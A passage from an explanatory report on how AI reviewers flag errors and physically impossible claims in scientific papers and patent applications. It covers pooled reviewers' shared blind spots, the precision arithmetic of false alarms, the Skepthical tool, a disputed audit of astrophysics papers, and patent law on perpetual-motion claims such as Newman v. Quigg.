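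Most of the other tests reveal little about omissions. In Nguyen's test, a reviewer gets credit only if it quotes the altered passage, and in Xi's it has to highlight the faulty text. Both rules suit changed text much better than missing text, so a high score on either test is weak evidence that a model would ask for the missing cooling temperature.

### Pooling several reviewers

Different models find partly different errors, so combining their flags raises recall. Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best single system caught 71. In Nguyen's test, six models combined found 83.3% of the errors, while the best single model found 71.6%.

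How much a pool misses can also show whether its members have the same blind spots. If system i finds a share rᵢ of the errors and the systems miss errors independently, the share that all of them miss is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

Two systems that each find 70% would then miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% between them. For the three tests with pooled results, the formula gives:

| Test | Systems pooled | Best single recall | Pooled recall | Missed by all if independent | Actually missed by all |
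|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 6 | 71.6% | 83.3% | 0.7% | 16.7% |
| Litvak | 11 | 71% | 93% | 0.02% | 7% |
| *K2-Horizon* | 11 | 77.4% | 90.0% | 0.08% | 10.0% |

The systems clearly don't miss errors independently. The comparison is a little unfair because Litvak's pool includes several versions and settings of the same models. But even with only the best system from each of the five companies, the formula would predict that all five miss the same 2% of the errors, far less than 7%.

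Flaws in the tests may explain some of the gap. Nguyen's team audited 40 planted errors and found that seven (17.5%) were invalid or ambiguous. Such items could explain much of the 16.7% that no model found. In MathErrataBench, 57 of the 72 issues that every model missed were minor and only one was serious, so the models together did well on serious issues. The seven misses in Litvak's study look more like a real shared weakness, because they are all of one type.

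This makes agreement between models weaker evidence than it seems when checking technical documents. If eleven models all fail to flag a claim, that is much weaker evidence for the claim than eleven independent readings would be, because the models may all have overlooked the same missing temperature.

Pooling also produces many more comments to read. The eleven systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments on ten papers, although many would be duplicates. GPT-5.5 alone made 512. The pool caught 22 extra errors but added about 3,100 comments, and Litvak did not measure how many of those were right.

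A single stronger model can be a better choice than several weaker ones combined. In MathErrataBench, GPT-6-Astra alone found 555 issues, while six open-weight models together found 526. Running the same model repeatedly is less dependable: it doubled o3's yield on SPOT, but when Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, the repeat runs found nothing new.

Human reviewers might catch some of the flaws that models miss. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments with official conference reviews of 70 papers and found that the AI systems and human reviewers mostly commented on different paragraphs. However, the human reviewers concentrated on broad matters such as novelty and scope, while the AI systems raised more points about mathematics and experiments. A human reviewer working in the usual way might therefore not recalculate the figure that every model had missed.

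## How flags are verified, and how many are false

Most of the tests on full papers measured recall, but whoever receives the flags also needs to know how many are wrong. That depends on the reviewer's recall r, its false-alarm rate f and the base rate p. Out of N documents, the reviewer correctly flags rpN and wrongly flags f(1 − p)N, so

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose an office screens 10,000 documents and 1% of them contain an impossible claim. A checker with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 90 of the 100 flawed documents and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right. At the same recall, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would reduce the false flags to about 50, and about 65% of all flags would be right.

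Dividing the right flags by the wrong ones gives a handier version of the formula:

right flags / wrong flags = (r/f) × p/(1 − p)

If 1% of documents are flawed, there are 99 sound documents for every flawed one. For half of its flags to be right, a checker therefore has to be 99 times as likely to flag a flawed document as a sound one. The second checker above exceeds this ratio, at 180, but the first reaches only 18.

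Once recall is high, raising it further barely improves precision. Perfect recall would lift the first checker's precision from 15% to 17%. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best recall on public policy evaluation papers that each contained a single error rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. An office couldn't use the 99% figure to work out how many false flags to expect.

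### Base rates and published precision figures

The base rate of errors can change quickly. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger on Proofs and Prompts, compares mathematics preprints from before and after the start of August 2026. In 5.95% of the 656 earlier papers, AI found a counterexample that would force the authors to rework a central claim, compared with 1.46% of the 137 later ones. Many mathematicians now check their drafts with AI before posting them, which probably explains some of the drop. However, the later percentage represents only two papers.

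If those percentages were the true base rates, the same checker, with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a precision of 53% on the earlier papers and 21% on the later ones. Its recall would probably fall too, because authors who use similar tools remove the errors that such tools find most easily.

Published precision figures range from very low to perfect, partly because researchers count different things. In the SPOT test, 6.1% of o3's flags matched a listed error. Bianchi and colleagues had experts check 316 possible mistakes that their GPT-5 checker had flagged in published AI papers, and 83.2% were real. The researchers counted any objective mistake. Such mistakes are much more common than impossible claims, so an office that cares only about impossible claims can't assume that 83% of its flags would be right.

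Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports an even better result in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* He used AI to check a few dozen papers in areas he knows, and it flagged a mistake in five of them. He checked all five flags himself and found them correct. One was in a 2023 paper of his own, in a section he already had doubts about. Five out of five is encouraging, but a checker whose flags are right only 55% of the time would also get that result about once in twenty tries.

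### How Skepthical tests what a paper states

One way to reduce false flags is to use a program to test the paper's statements. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues built an AI reviewer, Skepthical, that does this where possible (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). It has separate modules for mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems.

In the mathematics module, a language model picks out the paper's central equations and writes code to test them. A model from a different company checks that the code matches the paper. Computer algebra software then tests whether the two sides of an equation are equal, and tries ten random sets of values if the equation contains free symbols. Another program checks the units, so it can catch a formula that adds a mass to a pure number. Finally, a model combines the results and marks each statement as a pass, a fail or uncertain.

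Checking the algebra can't reveal a wrong starting equation, because every later step may follow correctly from it. One of the errors that Zubeldia's team planted concerns the Lorentz factor γ, which describes how time slows for a moving object. With speed v as a fraction of the speed of light, the correct formula is γ² = 1/(1 − v²). The altered paper has γ² = 1/√(1 − v²), which gives γ² = 1.25 instead of 1.56 at 60% of the speed of light. To catch errors like this, the second model also relies on its own knowledge to compare equations that a paper states without derivation with their standard forms.

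Much of the numbers module is devoted to checking that a number is really in the paper. Two models from different companies list the numerical statements, and each must quote at least eight consecutive words that contain the number. A program keeps only the statements on which both models agree. A third model then reads the quotation, without being told what the others found, and must report the same number. Ordinary Python code does the arithmetic only after these checks, such as adding up a table or checking a percentage. For example, one altered paper describes a speedup of about 200 times, from 13 hours to 6 minutes, but 13 hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes.

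A final model looks for conflicts that the fixed checks can't find, such as a quantity given different values in distant parts of the paper. Skepthical marks these findings as unverified and discards any whose quotation isn't in the paper.

To check citations, Skepthical automatically downloads the papers cited for up to ten important statements, plus up to three that look suspicious. A model still has to judge whether each paper supports the statement, using only the attached paper. The whole review takes about 24 minutes for a typical 12-page astrophysics paper.

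### Detection with and without tools

Zubeldia and colleagues compared Skepthical with eleven other reviewers on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. All the preprints were newer than the models' training data and no longer than 20 pages. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies. Each altered copy contained four errors, one for each of Skepthical's modules. Across the three altered copies, each type of error appeared once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors.

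A subtle numerical error might change 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract. In a blatant one, the text describes 40% of a set of models as physically inadmissible and "the remaining" 75% as acceptable.

Three models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each worked with two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other was 978 lines of instructions adapted from Skepthical. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, used Opus 4.7 with the same two kinds of prompt. The other three reviewers were publicly available tools. This table gives the share of planted errors that some of the reviewers found:

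| Reviewer | Can use tools | Astrophysics: numbers | Astrophysics: mathematics | Astrophysics: all errors | Machine learning: all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, short prompt | No | 55.8% | 32.5% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | Yes | 42.2% | 19.0% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Opus 4.7, long prompt | No | 79.1% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | Yes | 91.1% | 71.4% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
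| GPT-5.5, long prompt | No | 79.5% | 75.6% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | Yes | 80.0% | 73.8% | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Access to tools didn't help by itself. With the short prompt, Claude Code wrote no scripts for the astrophysics papers and found fewer errors than Opus 4.7 did without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 scripts, and its detection rate was higher than that of Opus 4.7 without tools by 12 percentage points for numerical errors and 16 points for mathematical ones. Tools made no clear difference on the machine-learning papers, which contained fewer formulas and numbers to check. Giving models Python also did not clearly increase the number of impossible designs they rejected in Yang and Wang's tests.

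Claude Code could fetch cited papers but never did, even with the long prompt. Skepthical has to fetch them, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code. In machine learning, Claude Code found slightly more than Skepthical, probably because the models' training had covered that literature better.

Skepthical beat GPT-5.5 in astrophysics but not in machine learning. A shorter version of the long prompt raised GPT-5.5's astrophysics score to 68.9%, too close to Skepthical's to tell which is better. So a good model with a good prompt may find nearly as many errors as Skepthical, and newer models have come out since. Skepthical's clearer advantage is that a person can rerun the code behind many of its mathematical and numerical flags.

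### False flags on clean papers

The researchers also counted how many of the flags on the clean copies were clearly false. Apart from two small open-weight tools, every reviewer had a false-flag rate below 9% in astrophysics, and most were below 10% in machine learning. For Skepthical, about three of 106 flags in astrophysics (2.8%) and four of 99 in machine learning (4.0%) were clearly false.

Flags about mathematics were false much more often. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the flags about general problems. Mathematics accounted for half of all false flags in both fields. This is discouraging for finding impossible claims, because a flag that a design exceeds a physical limit usually depends on mathematics.

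These percentages are shares of flags, so they can't be used as f, which is a share of sound documents. Skepthical raised about seven flags per clean astrophysics paper. If an office stopped every paper that got a flag, it would probably stop nearly all of them. Even if only the clearly false flags counted, the three in astrophysics would affect between one and three of the 15 papers, or 7% to 20%. Putting 2.8% into the formula would make Skepthical look far more precise than 7% to 20% would. An office needs to know how many sound papers get a false flag for breaking a physical law, and Zubeldia and colleagues did not count those separately.

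The share of flags that are false can also rise even when the number of false flags falls. On the machine-learning papers, the long prompt cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but it cut its total flags from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. In astrophysics, Opus 4.7 with the short prompt had the lowest false share, 1.0%, partly because it raised very few flags about mathematics or numbers.

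The false-flag figures are less certain than the detection figures. Skepthical's own mathematics module decided which mathematical flags were false, so any mistakes it made would affect the 30% and 67% figures. Three AI models judged the general flags, and their verdicts correlated only moderately, at 0.32 to 0.58. When a panel of models judged whether a reviewer had found a planted error, the correlations were at least 0.90. A human checked the detection results for only one paper and did not check the false flags.

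### False-alarm rates for the same auditor

Dong (2026) measured false-alarm rates in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. A language model read each scientific program eight times, and Dong counted the program as flagged if any reading raised a serious objection. When the prompt opened with the whole research problem, the model flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. It sometimes objected that a single step didn't solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the prompt to focus on the step the program had to perform, the rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%.

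With the better prompt, the auditor was still only about twice as likely to flag a defective program as a correct one. It did better on datasets, where it flagged 65 of 140 faulty sets and 2.9% of the clean ones, a ratio of 16. If 1% of items were faulty, the ratio would have to be 99 for half of the flags to be right, and both ratios are far below that. Code probably contains errors much more than 1% of the time, so a ratio of two may be tolerable there, but it would be far too low for picking a few impossible inventions out of thousands of applications.

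Adding readings makes each flag weaker evidence. On general-purpose code, eight readings by one model flagged 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. Twenty readings pooled from three families of auditors flagged 48.2% and 36.0%, so the ratio of the two rates fell from 1.9 to 1.3. On the datasets, combining the model with an ordinary program worked better. Dong's program tested each dataset against the rules in its documentation and flagged 92 of the 140 faulty sets and no clean ones. Together, the program and the model flagged 112 of the faulty sets, and the ratio rose from 16 for the model alone to about 28.

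Some of the apparent false alarms were correct. Dong read every flag on a supposedly clean item in the studies of datasets and reported results, and found that the model had caught real defects in how he had built the items.

### Errors that are consistent throughout

In the study of reported results, each item had a written report, a file of results and a log of the computer run. A simple program that traced every number back to its source flagged all 49 items in which these disagreed. It flagged none of another 25 in which the result was wrong in the same way in all three places. The language model flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21.

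A sincere inventor's mistake is usually consistent with the rest of the document, so the checker has to compare the claim with something outside it, such as a physical law.

Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, used physical laws to clean up data that a language model had extracted from papers. Their database covers the Pockels effect, in which an electric field changes how much a crystal bends light. The change is proportional to the field, and the Pockels coefficients give the size of the change in different directions.

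The researchers propose five layers of checks. The first tests whether a value has the right format and a recorded source. The second applies physical rules, and the third compares the value with those in other papers. In the fourth, a machine-learning model flags values that don't fit its predictions. In the fifth, people review the most suspicious values first.

Some of the physical rules come from symmetry. Certain crystals look the same if every point is moved to the opposite side of the centre. In such a crystal, reversing the electric field can't alter its effect on light. But the Pockels effect is proportional to the field, so reversing the field must also reverse the effect. For a coefficient r and a field E, this means

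rE = r(−E)

which holds for every field only if r is zero. Any other value in the database must be wrong. A program can apply this rule without knowing any measured value, as long as it has the right crystal structure.

In the latest run, the software extracted 816 values, rejected 187 and held 215 for review. The researchers then checked 112 of the accepted values, using three papers for which they had reliable data, and found 30 defective. Simple checks that needed no reference data, mostly symmetry rules applied to more types of crystal, caught 21 of the 30.

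Other physical rules link several properties of the same crystal through an equation. Manoj and colleagues introduced ten realistic errors into measurements of two well-studied crystals, barium titanate and potassium niobate. The equations exposed eight of the errors and pointed to the value that was wrong. A violated equation is rarely a false alarm if the measurements are accurate and describe the same material under the same conditions. But many papers don't give all the quantities an equation needs, so this test can check only a small part of a typical database.

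Together, the layers found 81% of the errors in a controlled test, and 85% of their flags were right. That precision depends on how many errors the researchers put into the data, so it wouldn't be the same elsewhere.

### Limits that a program can calculate

Manoj and colleagues give a limit for batteries that a program could apply much more widely. The charge that a gram of electrode material can store, in milliampere-hours, is at most

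nF/(3.6M)

where n is the number of electrons that each formula unit can exchange, F is the charge of a mole of electrons (96,485 coulombs) and M is the mass in grams of a mole of the material. The factor 3.6 converts coulombs into milliampere-hours. Lithium iron phosphate, a common battery material, exchanges one electron per unit and has a molar mass of about 158 grams, so its limit is 170 mAh per gram. A paper that reports 250 for this material deserves a flag.

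Even when a flagged value is impossible, the mistake may come from the software that extracted it and not from the paper. Battery researchers may report charge per gram of active material, per gram of the whole electrode, or per square centimetre. Software that confuses these can turn a sound measurement into an impossible one. In the Pockels database, only about half of the extracted values matched a set of 303 that the researchers had read by hand. In an earlier run, nearly half of the mismatches were correct numbers with the wrong label or conditions. Checking a flag therefore starts with rereading the original sentence or table.

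Errors also tend to be more common among the most impressive values. In the controlled test, 89% of the twenty largest values were errors before the data were cleaned, a much higher rate than in the database as a whole. A checker that starts with record-breaking claims should therefore have better precision, but some of those claims will be genuine breakthroughs.

### The audit that reported 872 errors in astrophysics

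In November 2026, astrophysicists and computer scientists argued over a much more ambitious use of flags, an audit of published astrophysics papers with Claude Opus 5.5. The physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer had announced on X that the audit had identified 872 major errors, most of them still uncorrected. He said the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000.

Durrett (2026), a computer scientist who works with astronomers, replied in *In defense of astrophysics* that much of this was misleading. He pointed out that 50,269 papers had gone through only a shallow screen for problems such as copied text, traces of chatbot writing, retractions and leftover editing notes, and that this screen had found very little. All 872 errors came from the only 659 papers that the project had examined in detail, which were the 200 most cited and 459 that it added later. That is about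 1.3 "major errors" per paper, which suggests that either the papers are very poor or the audit used the term loosely.

Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few of the flags on papers he knew. The first entry on the list concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues on how a galaxy's mass relates to its heavy-element content. The paper reports that simulations match how this relation has changed over time. According to the audit, the match depends on mixing different calibrations, the methods astronomers use to estimate heavy-element content from measured light.

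Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so he did not consider it an error. He also found the audit's corrected version barely readable and too reliant on one calibration that the field generally avoids. Torrey co-wrote one of the papers that the audit listed as criticising the 2015 paper, so he is hardly defending it blindly.

No program could have settled that case, because the disagreement is about how close a match has to be. The fourth entry is a better candidate for checking by program. It concerns a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on including exploding stars in galaxy simulations. According to the audit, the method boosts the push on each neighbouring bit of gas separately, which breaks the exact conservation of momentum that the paper claims.

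This could happen if the method multiplies the pushes on the surrounding gas by different amounts. Seen from the exploding star, those pushes should cancel out. For example, pushes of +1 and −1 cancel, but multiplying the first by 3 and the second by 2 leaves a push of +1. A program could add up the pushes in the real simulation and check whether they cancel. An expert would still have to decide whether the paper's claim was meant to cover the multiplied pushes, and whether a small remainder would change any result.

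Durrett concluded that many of the 872 flagged errors were the AI's own mistakes and that experts could spot them quickly. But Torrey looked at only a few papers, and he chose ones he knew, so his verdicts can't be used to estimate what share of the flags is false. Specialists could estimate that share to within about ten percentage points by judging a random sample of 100 flags. Bianchi's sample of 316 reduced the uncertainty to about four points.

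The dispute also shows that a model's score on short problems is a poor guide to how reliable its flags are on real papers. Opus 5.5 had made no mistakes on Yang and Wang's 70 impossible and 70 valid designs, but each of those problems had a definite limit and a correct answer. In the astrophysics papers, the model also had to decide what counted as an error.

Checking flags takes a lot of time. If a specialist needed half an hour for each one, checking all 872 would take 436 hours, or about eleven working weeks. Durrett's main complaint was that people were now spending their time correcting the AI's mistakes, although the aim had been for the AI to correct theirs.

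### Which checks to give to a program

A program can confirm that a quotation and a number appear in the document. It can also redo arithmetic, compare units, apply symmetry rules, and calculate a limit once it has the formula and the inputs. A program can therefore do the whole Carnot calculation for the generator with a claimed efficiency of 40% from heat at 90 °C.

Deciding whether the Carnot formula applies is harder to automate, because it requires working out what kind of machine the inventor means and whether any inputs are missing. Language models can propose answers, and Dong's auditor caught faults that a fixed program missed. But if false-alarm rates are similar to those he measured on code, an expert should confirm a model's answer before anyone rejects a document. An expert also has to judge cases like Torrey's first one, where nobody disputes the numbers but the authors' conclusion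 may be unreasonable.

Even a modest program could save the expert a lot of work. If it cleared 80% of the false flags among the 585 in the first example, and wrongly cleared 5% of the right ones, about 185 flags would remain, and 46% of them would be right instead of 15%. At half an hour per flag, the expert's work would fall from about 290 hours to 92.

How much of the expert's time the program saves depends on how it handles inconclusive checks, for example when the cooling temperature is missing. If it counts them as passes, it will clear impossible claims whenever the document omits the number needed to refute them. If a check is inconclusive, the flag should go to the expert with a note of what is missing.

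## Patent applications for inventions that cannot work

A patent examiner who concludes that an invention is impossible still needs a legal reason to refuse it. US and European patent laws do not specifically ban impossible machines, so examiners rely on two general requirements that such machines fail. The invention must be useful, and the application must explain to a skilled person how to make and use it, which lawyers call enablement.

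It matters a lot whether an impossible statement appears in an application's description, which explains the invention, or in its patent claims, the numbered list that defines what the patent would protect. An impossible number in the description does not always make the patent claims invalid.

### The grounds for refusal

Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* (2013), examiners must treat an applicant's factual statements about an invention's use as true unless they have evidence against them. To reject an invention as incredible, an examiner must show that a skilled person would more likely than not disbelieve the stated use. The examiner should cite documents where possible, and otherwise explain the science. The applicant can reply with evidence or arguments, or amend the patent claims.

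The Carnot calculation would be a good explanation of why the generator cannot reach its claimed efficiency of 40%. It would not be enough for a model to say only that the machine "violates thermodynamics."

Examiners who reject an invention as useless also reject it for lack of enablement, since nobody can teach the use of a machine that does not work. But an invention counts as useless only if it is "totally incapable of achieving a useful result", according to a court ruling quoted in the guidelines. Suppose the inventor's generator turns 5% of the heat into electricity, and the description says 40%. If the patent claim covers a generator with certain parts, the machine has a use, and the false figure in the description may not prevent a patent. If the patent claim itself requires 40%, no machine can satisfy it.

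The European Patent Office (EPO) makes a similar distinction. Its Guidelines for Examination give the perpetual motion machine as an example of an invention that nobody can carry out because it contradicts well-established physical laws. The examiner objects under Article 83 of the European Patent Convention that the application does not disclose a workable invention. If the patent claims specify what the machine does, and not only how it is built, the examiner also objects that the machine is not "susceptible of industrial application", the European counterpart of the usefulness requirement.

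An EPO appeal board ruled on a device for low-temperature nuclear fusion in decision T 541/96. The board held that when an invention seems to conflict with accepted physics, the application must contain enough detail to convince a skilled person with mainstream views that the invention works. The burden therefore falls on the applicant sooner than under the US guidelines.

The USPTO can also demand a working model. From 1836 to 1870, the law generally required applicants to submit models. The office now rarely asks for one, but its examination manual makes an exception for perpetual motion. Applicants whose inventions raise other doubts may choose how to prove that they work. According to IPWatchdog's *The Patent Law of Perpetual Motion* (2011), an inventor who claims more energy out than in must supply a prototype before the office will examine the application. The office has no laboratory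 of its own, so someone else has to do the testing.

### Newman v. Quigg

The best-known test of such a machine took place in the 1980s. Joseph Newman, an inventor from Mississippi, applied in 1980 for a patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". His battery-powered devices looked much like ordinary electric motors, with a heavy magnet that moved inside or beside an unusually long coil of copper wire. According to *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Newman believed that matter consists of spinning electromagnetic particles and that his machine released some of their energy. One of his patent claims covered a device that produces more energy than it takes in.

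The examiner rejected Newman's application for insufficient disclosure, and the patent office's appeal board agreed in 1982. The board accepted that a skilled worker could build the motor, but not that its efficiency could exceed 100%. If it could, part of the motor's output could replace the batteries and it would run forever.

Newman replied that the extra energy came from matter, in line with Einstein's E = mc². If so, the machine would not violate the conservation of energy, because it would have a hidden source of fuel. A device that gained one watt this way would lose only about a third of a microgram in a year, so nobody could refute him by weighing it. The board answered that he had given no evidence of any such conversion and no instructions for achieving it.

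Newman sued the office and nearly won. The court appointed a special master to study the evidence, which included reports from universities and elsewhere that the device produced more electrical energy than its batteries supplied. The master doubted Newman's theory. However, *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, records that the master also found "overwhelming" evidence that the prototype worked and no factual evidence to the contrary. A language model reading the file at that point would have had to make the same choice between a general law of physics and favourable measurements. If it had trusted the applicant's data, it would have recommended a patent.

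The court sent the application to a second examiner, who rejected it and demanded three working models. Newman refused to supply them, and the court eventually ordered him to hand over one device to the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory.

Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986), in *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*, compared the power drawn from the batteries with the power that reached a resistor connected across the coil. This is harder than it sounds because the device produced short, sharp pulses. The average power in a resistor R is

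P = V²/R

where V is the root-mean-square voltage, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. The peaks of Newman's pulses could be about ten times this average. Anyone who put the peak voltage into the formula would overestimate the power about a hundredfold. There is no evidence that Newman's supporters made this particular mistake, but it shows how an honest experimenter could measure an energy gain that did not exist.

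Hebner and his colleagues therefore measured both input and output in at least two ways. Sparks kept burning the tape on the device's rotating switch, which lowered the device's efficiency, so the team often replaced the tape. In all 77 recorded measurements, the device used more power than it delivered, with an efficiency between 27% and 77%. A filter that removed the sharpest spikes lowered the measured input by about 3%, which made the device look slightly more efficient than it was.

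Newman's expert witness argued that those spikes were recharging the batteries, and the Bureau had not tested this. The district court held that the Bureau had no reason to test it. Newman had refused to say where the Bureau should measure the output, had not objected to the test plan, and had attended none of the tests.

In 1988, the court ruled that the device lacked utility because it did not do what Newman claimed, and that his application did not disclose enough. The appeals court upheld the decision in July 1989, almost nine years after he applied. It also said that inventors do not need to know how or why their inventions work, so Newman's strange theory would not have mattered much if the machine had produced the extra energy.

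### Impossible inventions with patents

In 2002, however, the USPTO granted patent 6,362,718 for a "motionless electromagnetic generator". The patent describes a device that powers both itself and an external load with energy from a permanent magnet, and states that this is not perpetual motion. But a permanent magnet cannot supply energy continuously. The field of a strong magnet with a volume of 100 cubic centimetres holds at most a few tens of joules, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for a few seconds.

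The patent's main claim, however, lists only parts: a magnet, a core, coils and a circuit that switches the current between the coils. Anyone could build this device, and with an external power supply it would behave like an inefficient transformer. An examiner or a model that read only this claim might find nothing impossible in it. The physical error is in the description, where the inventors explain the source of the power.

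Patent 6,960,975, granted in 2005, is different because its main claim includes the doubtful effect. It covers a "space vehicle propelled by the pressure of inflationary vacuum state". The vehicle is supposed to move by using a superconducting shield and electromagnetic fields to change the space around it. No experiment has shown that a shield can do this.

Neither patent is evidence that the invention works, because the USPTO normally grants patents without testing the invention. If it had tested the magnetic generator as thoroughly as Newman's device, it would have found no extra energy.

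### The risk of refusing a breakthrough

Stricter screening would stop more patents like these, but it could also stop inventions that only seem impossible. In *Patently Impossible*, Seymore (2011) argues that US patent examiners and courts already make this mistake too often. He distinguishes inventions that conflict with basic scientific laws, pseudoscience such as an electrified cage meant to strengthen extrasensory perception, and goals that are out of reach today but may not stay so, such as regrowing adult teeth. He worries that they mistake the last kind for one of the others.

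Seymore argues that the legal test encourages this error because it depends on whether a skilled person would believe the applicant. That can turn into a judgement on the whole field. In 1940, a US court treated baldness as incurable, and later courts cited the field's poor record as a reason for doubt. In 1988, US regulators approved minoxidil, a drug that regrows hair in some people. Cancer treatment had a similar history. In 1980, a court overturned the refusal of a patent on leukaemia drugs because the applicant's statements were no longer incredible.

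Skilled people can also be slow to accept a correct result. In 1951, Barbara McClintock published her work on genes that change position, and other scientists took about thirty years to accept it. She won a Nobel Prize for it in 1983. Patent examiners who wait for scientists to agree add further delay.

Seymore would have examiners stop asking whether an invention is believable and rely on enablement, which requires the application to teach a skilled person to make and use the invention without unreasonable experimentation. He puts particular weight on working examples. Examiners would still reject an impossible machine, since no instructions can make it work, but an inventor with a surprising result could get a patent by explaining how to reproduce it.

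The enablement question is also a better one to ask a language model, because it directs attention to what the application contains. Small models often rejected the materials claims only for lack of known evidence.

It would not solve everything, though. Newman's working examples and favourable test reports were misleading. A skilled person could follow the magnetic generator application to assemble the parts in its main claim. An examiner's judgement of how much experimentation is reasonable also depends partly on whether they expect the invention to work, so some of the old bias could return.

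A wrongly granted patent can help its owner impress investors and may be used to threaten people who make similar devices. A wrong refusal can deprive an inventor of protection for the kind of discovery the patent system is meant to encourage. Automated flags are therefore safest when they are based on limits that do not change with new discoveries, such as the Carnot limit. A flag based on a field's past failures should only prompt an examiner to ask for more evidence.

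### How much time examiners have

Examiners have little time for this work. *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites USPTO figures showing that the office received 475,223 applications in 2025. A further 837,928 were waiting for a first examination, and applicants waited an average of 20.5 months for a first decision. The backlog equals about 21 months of new applications, which is consistent with the average wait.

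According to the legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, a US examiner spends about 19 hours on an application, including the time to read it, search for earlier inventions, write decisions and deal with the applicant's replies. Government scientists took about three months to test Newman's device.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman studied what happens when examiners have less time. Comparing busy examiners with less busy ones would not be a fair test, because they may handle different technologies or have different standards. So the researchers followed the same examiners through promotions. The USPTO sets the hours for an application roughly as follows:

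hours = base hours for the technology / seniority factor

The factor is 0.7 for a junior examiner at grade GS-7 and 1.35 for a senior examiner at grade GS-14. With a base of 20 hours, the junior examiner gets about 29 hours and the senior one about 15.

After promotions that cut the time they had to review applications, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer rejections for obviousness and granted more patents. Growing experience could also make examiners more lenient, but it builds gradually, while the hours drop at each promotion. The extra patents also seemed to be weaker than average. This is good evidence that time pressure leads to bad patents in general, but weaker evidence about impossible inventions, because an obviousness rejection takes a long search, whereas an examiner may recognise a perpetual motion machine in minutes. Time pressure is more likely to affect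 the less recognisable cases, which need a calculation.

A quick automated check could help with those. If a model flagged 1% of a year's applications, or roughly 4,750, and an examiner spent half an hour on each, the work would take about 2,400 hours, about as long as 125 full examinations. An office of this size could spare that time. But if impossible inventions are rare, most of the flags would be false. Even when a flag was correct, preparing a proper rejection would take longer than half an hour.

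### What the patent tests measure

Researchers have tested models on several parts of patent examination, but not on identifying inventions that cannot work. The closest test is Wang and colleagues' PatRe, which uses the complete records of 480 recent US patents. In one task, a model plays the examiner and writes office actions, the letters in which the USPTO accepts or rejects an application. In another, it plays the applicant and answers a rejection.

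The models performed poorly at examining patent applications. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at choosing the right type of decision, with 52.8%. Always answering "allowed" would have scored about 45%, since 479 of the 1,075 office actions were allowances. Models often rejected applications that the USPTO had accepted, citing nonexistent conflicts with earlier patents. The models tested were older or smaller ones, such as GPT-5-mini, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

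The language models tested were much better at arguing for the patent applicant than at acting as the examiner. Three doctoral students in intellectual property rated GPT-5-mini's work at 6.9 out of 10 when it played the applicant and 3.6 when it played the examiner. This is a concern for examiners who face impossible inventions, because a sincere but mistaken inventor can now get a fluent reply to every objection, while the same model gives the examiner less help in finding objections.

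PatRe provides very little evidence on whether models can spot an invention that does not work. Enablement falls under section 112 of US patent law, which also covers clarity and other requirements, and PatRe does not score enablement separately. Lack of utility falls under section 101, which also excludes things like abstract ideas from patents. Only 55 of the 1,024 rejection grounds in the records came under section 101, and Wang and colleagues describe them all as concerning patent eligibility. Models missed 48.8% of the section 101 problems, but this does not show how they would have handled Newman's machine.

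The models also received the patent claims without the description, so they could not properly judge enablement, which depends on what the description contains. In one published example, a model rejected an extendable support leg on the grounds that the description, which the model had never seen, failed to explain how to make and use it. The model also cited the rule on clarity instead of the one on enablement.

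The instructions are partly responsible, because they told models not to mention missing information and to make reasonable assumptions and continue. A model that checks for impossible inventions needs to be told to request missing details, such as a cooling temperature, instead of assuming them.

Other tests are narrower. PANORAMA (2025) focuses on whether an invention is new and not obvious. PEDANTIC (2025) uses about 14,000 US patent claims to test whether models can find unclear wording. Large Qwen models struggled to outperform a simple statistical method at predicting which claims were unclear, even though they often identified the right reasons. This resembles the gap between recognizing and rejecting impossible claims in the engineering tests.

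Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025) tested language models on parts of the European Qualifying Examination, which people must pass to become European patent attorneys. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o1, scored 82% on questions with two possible answers, below what the researchers considered a professional standard. The questions test knowledge of patent law and how to apply it, so a model could answer all of them correctly without being able to calculate the efficiency limit of a heat engine.

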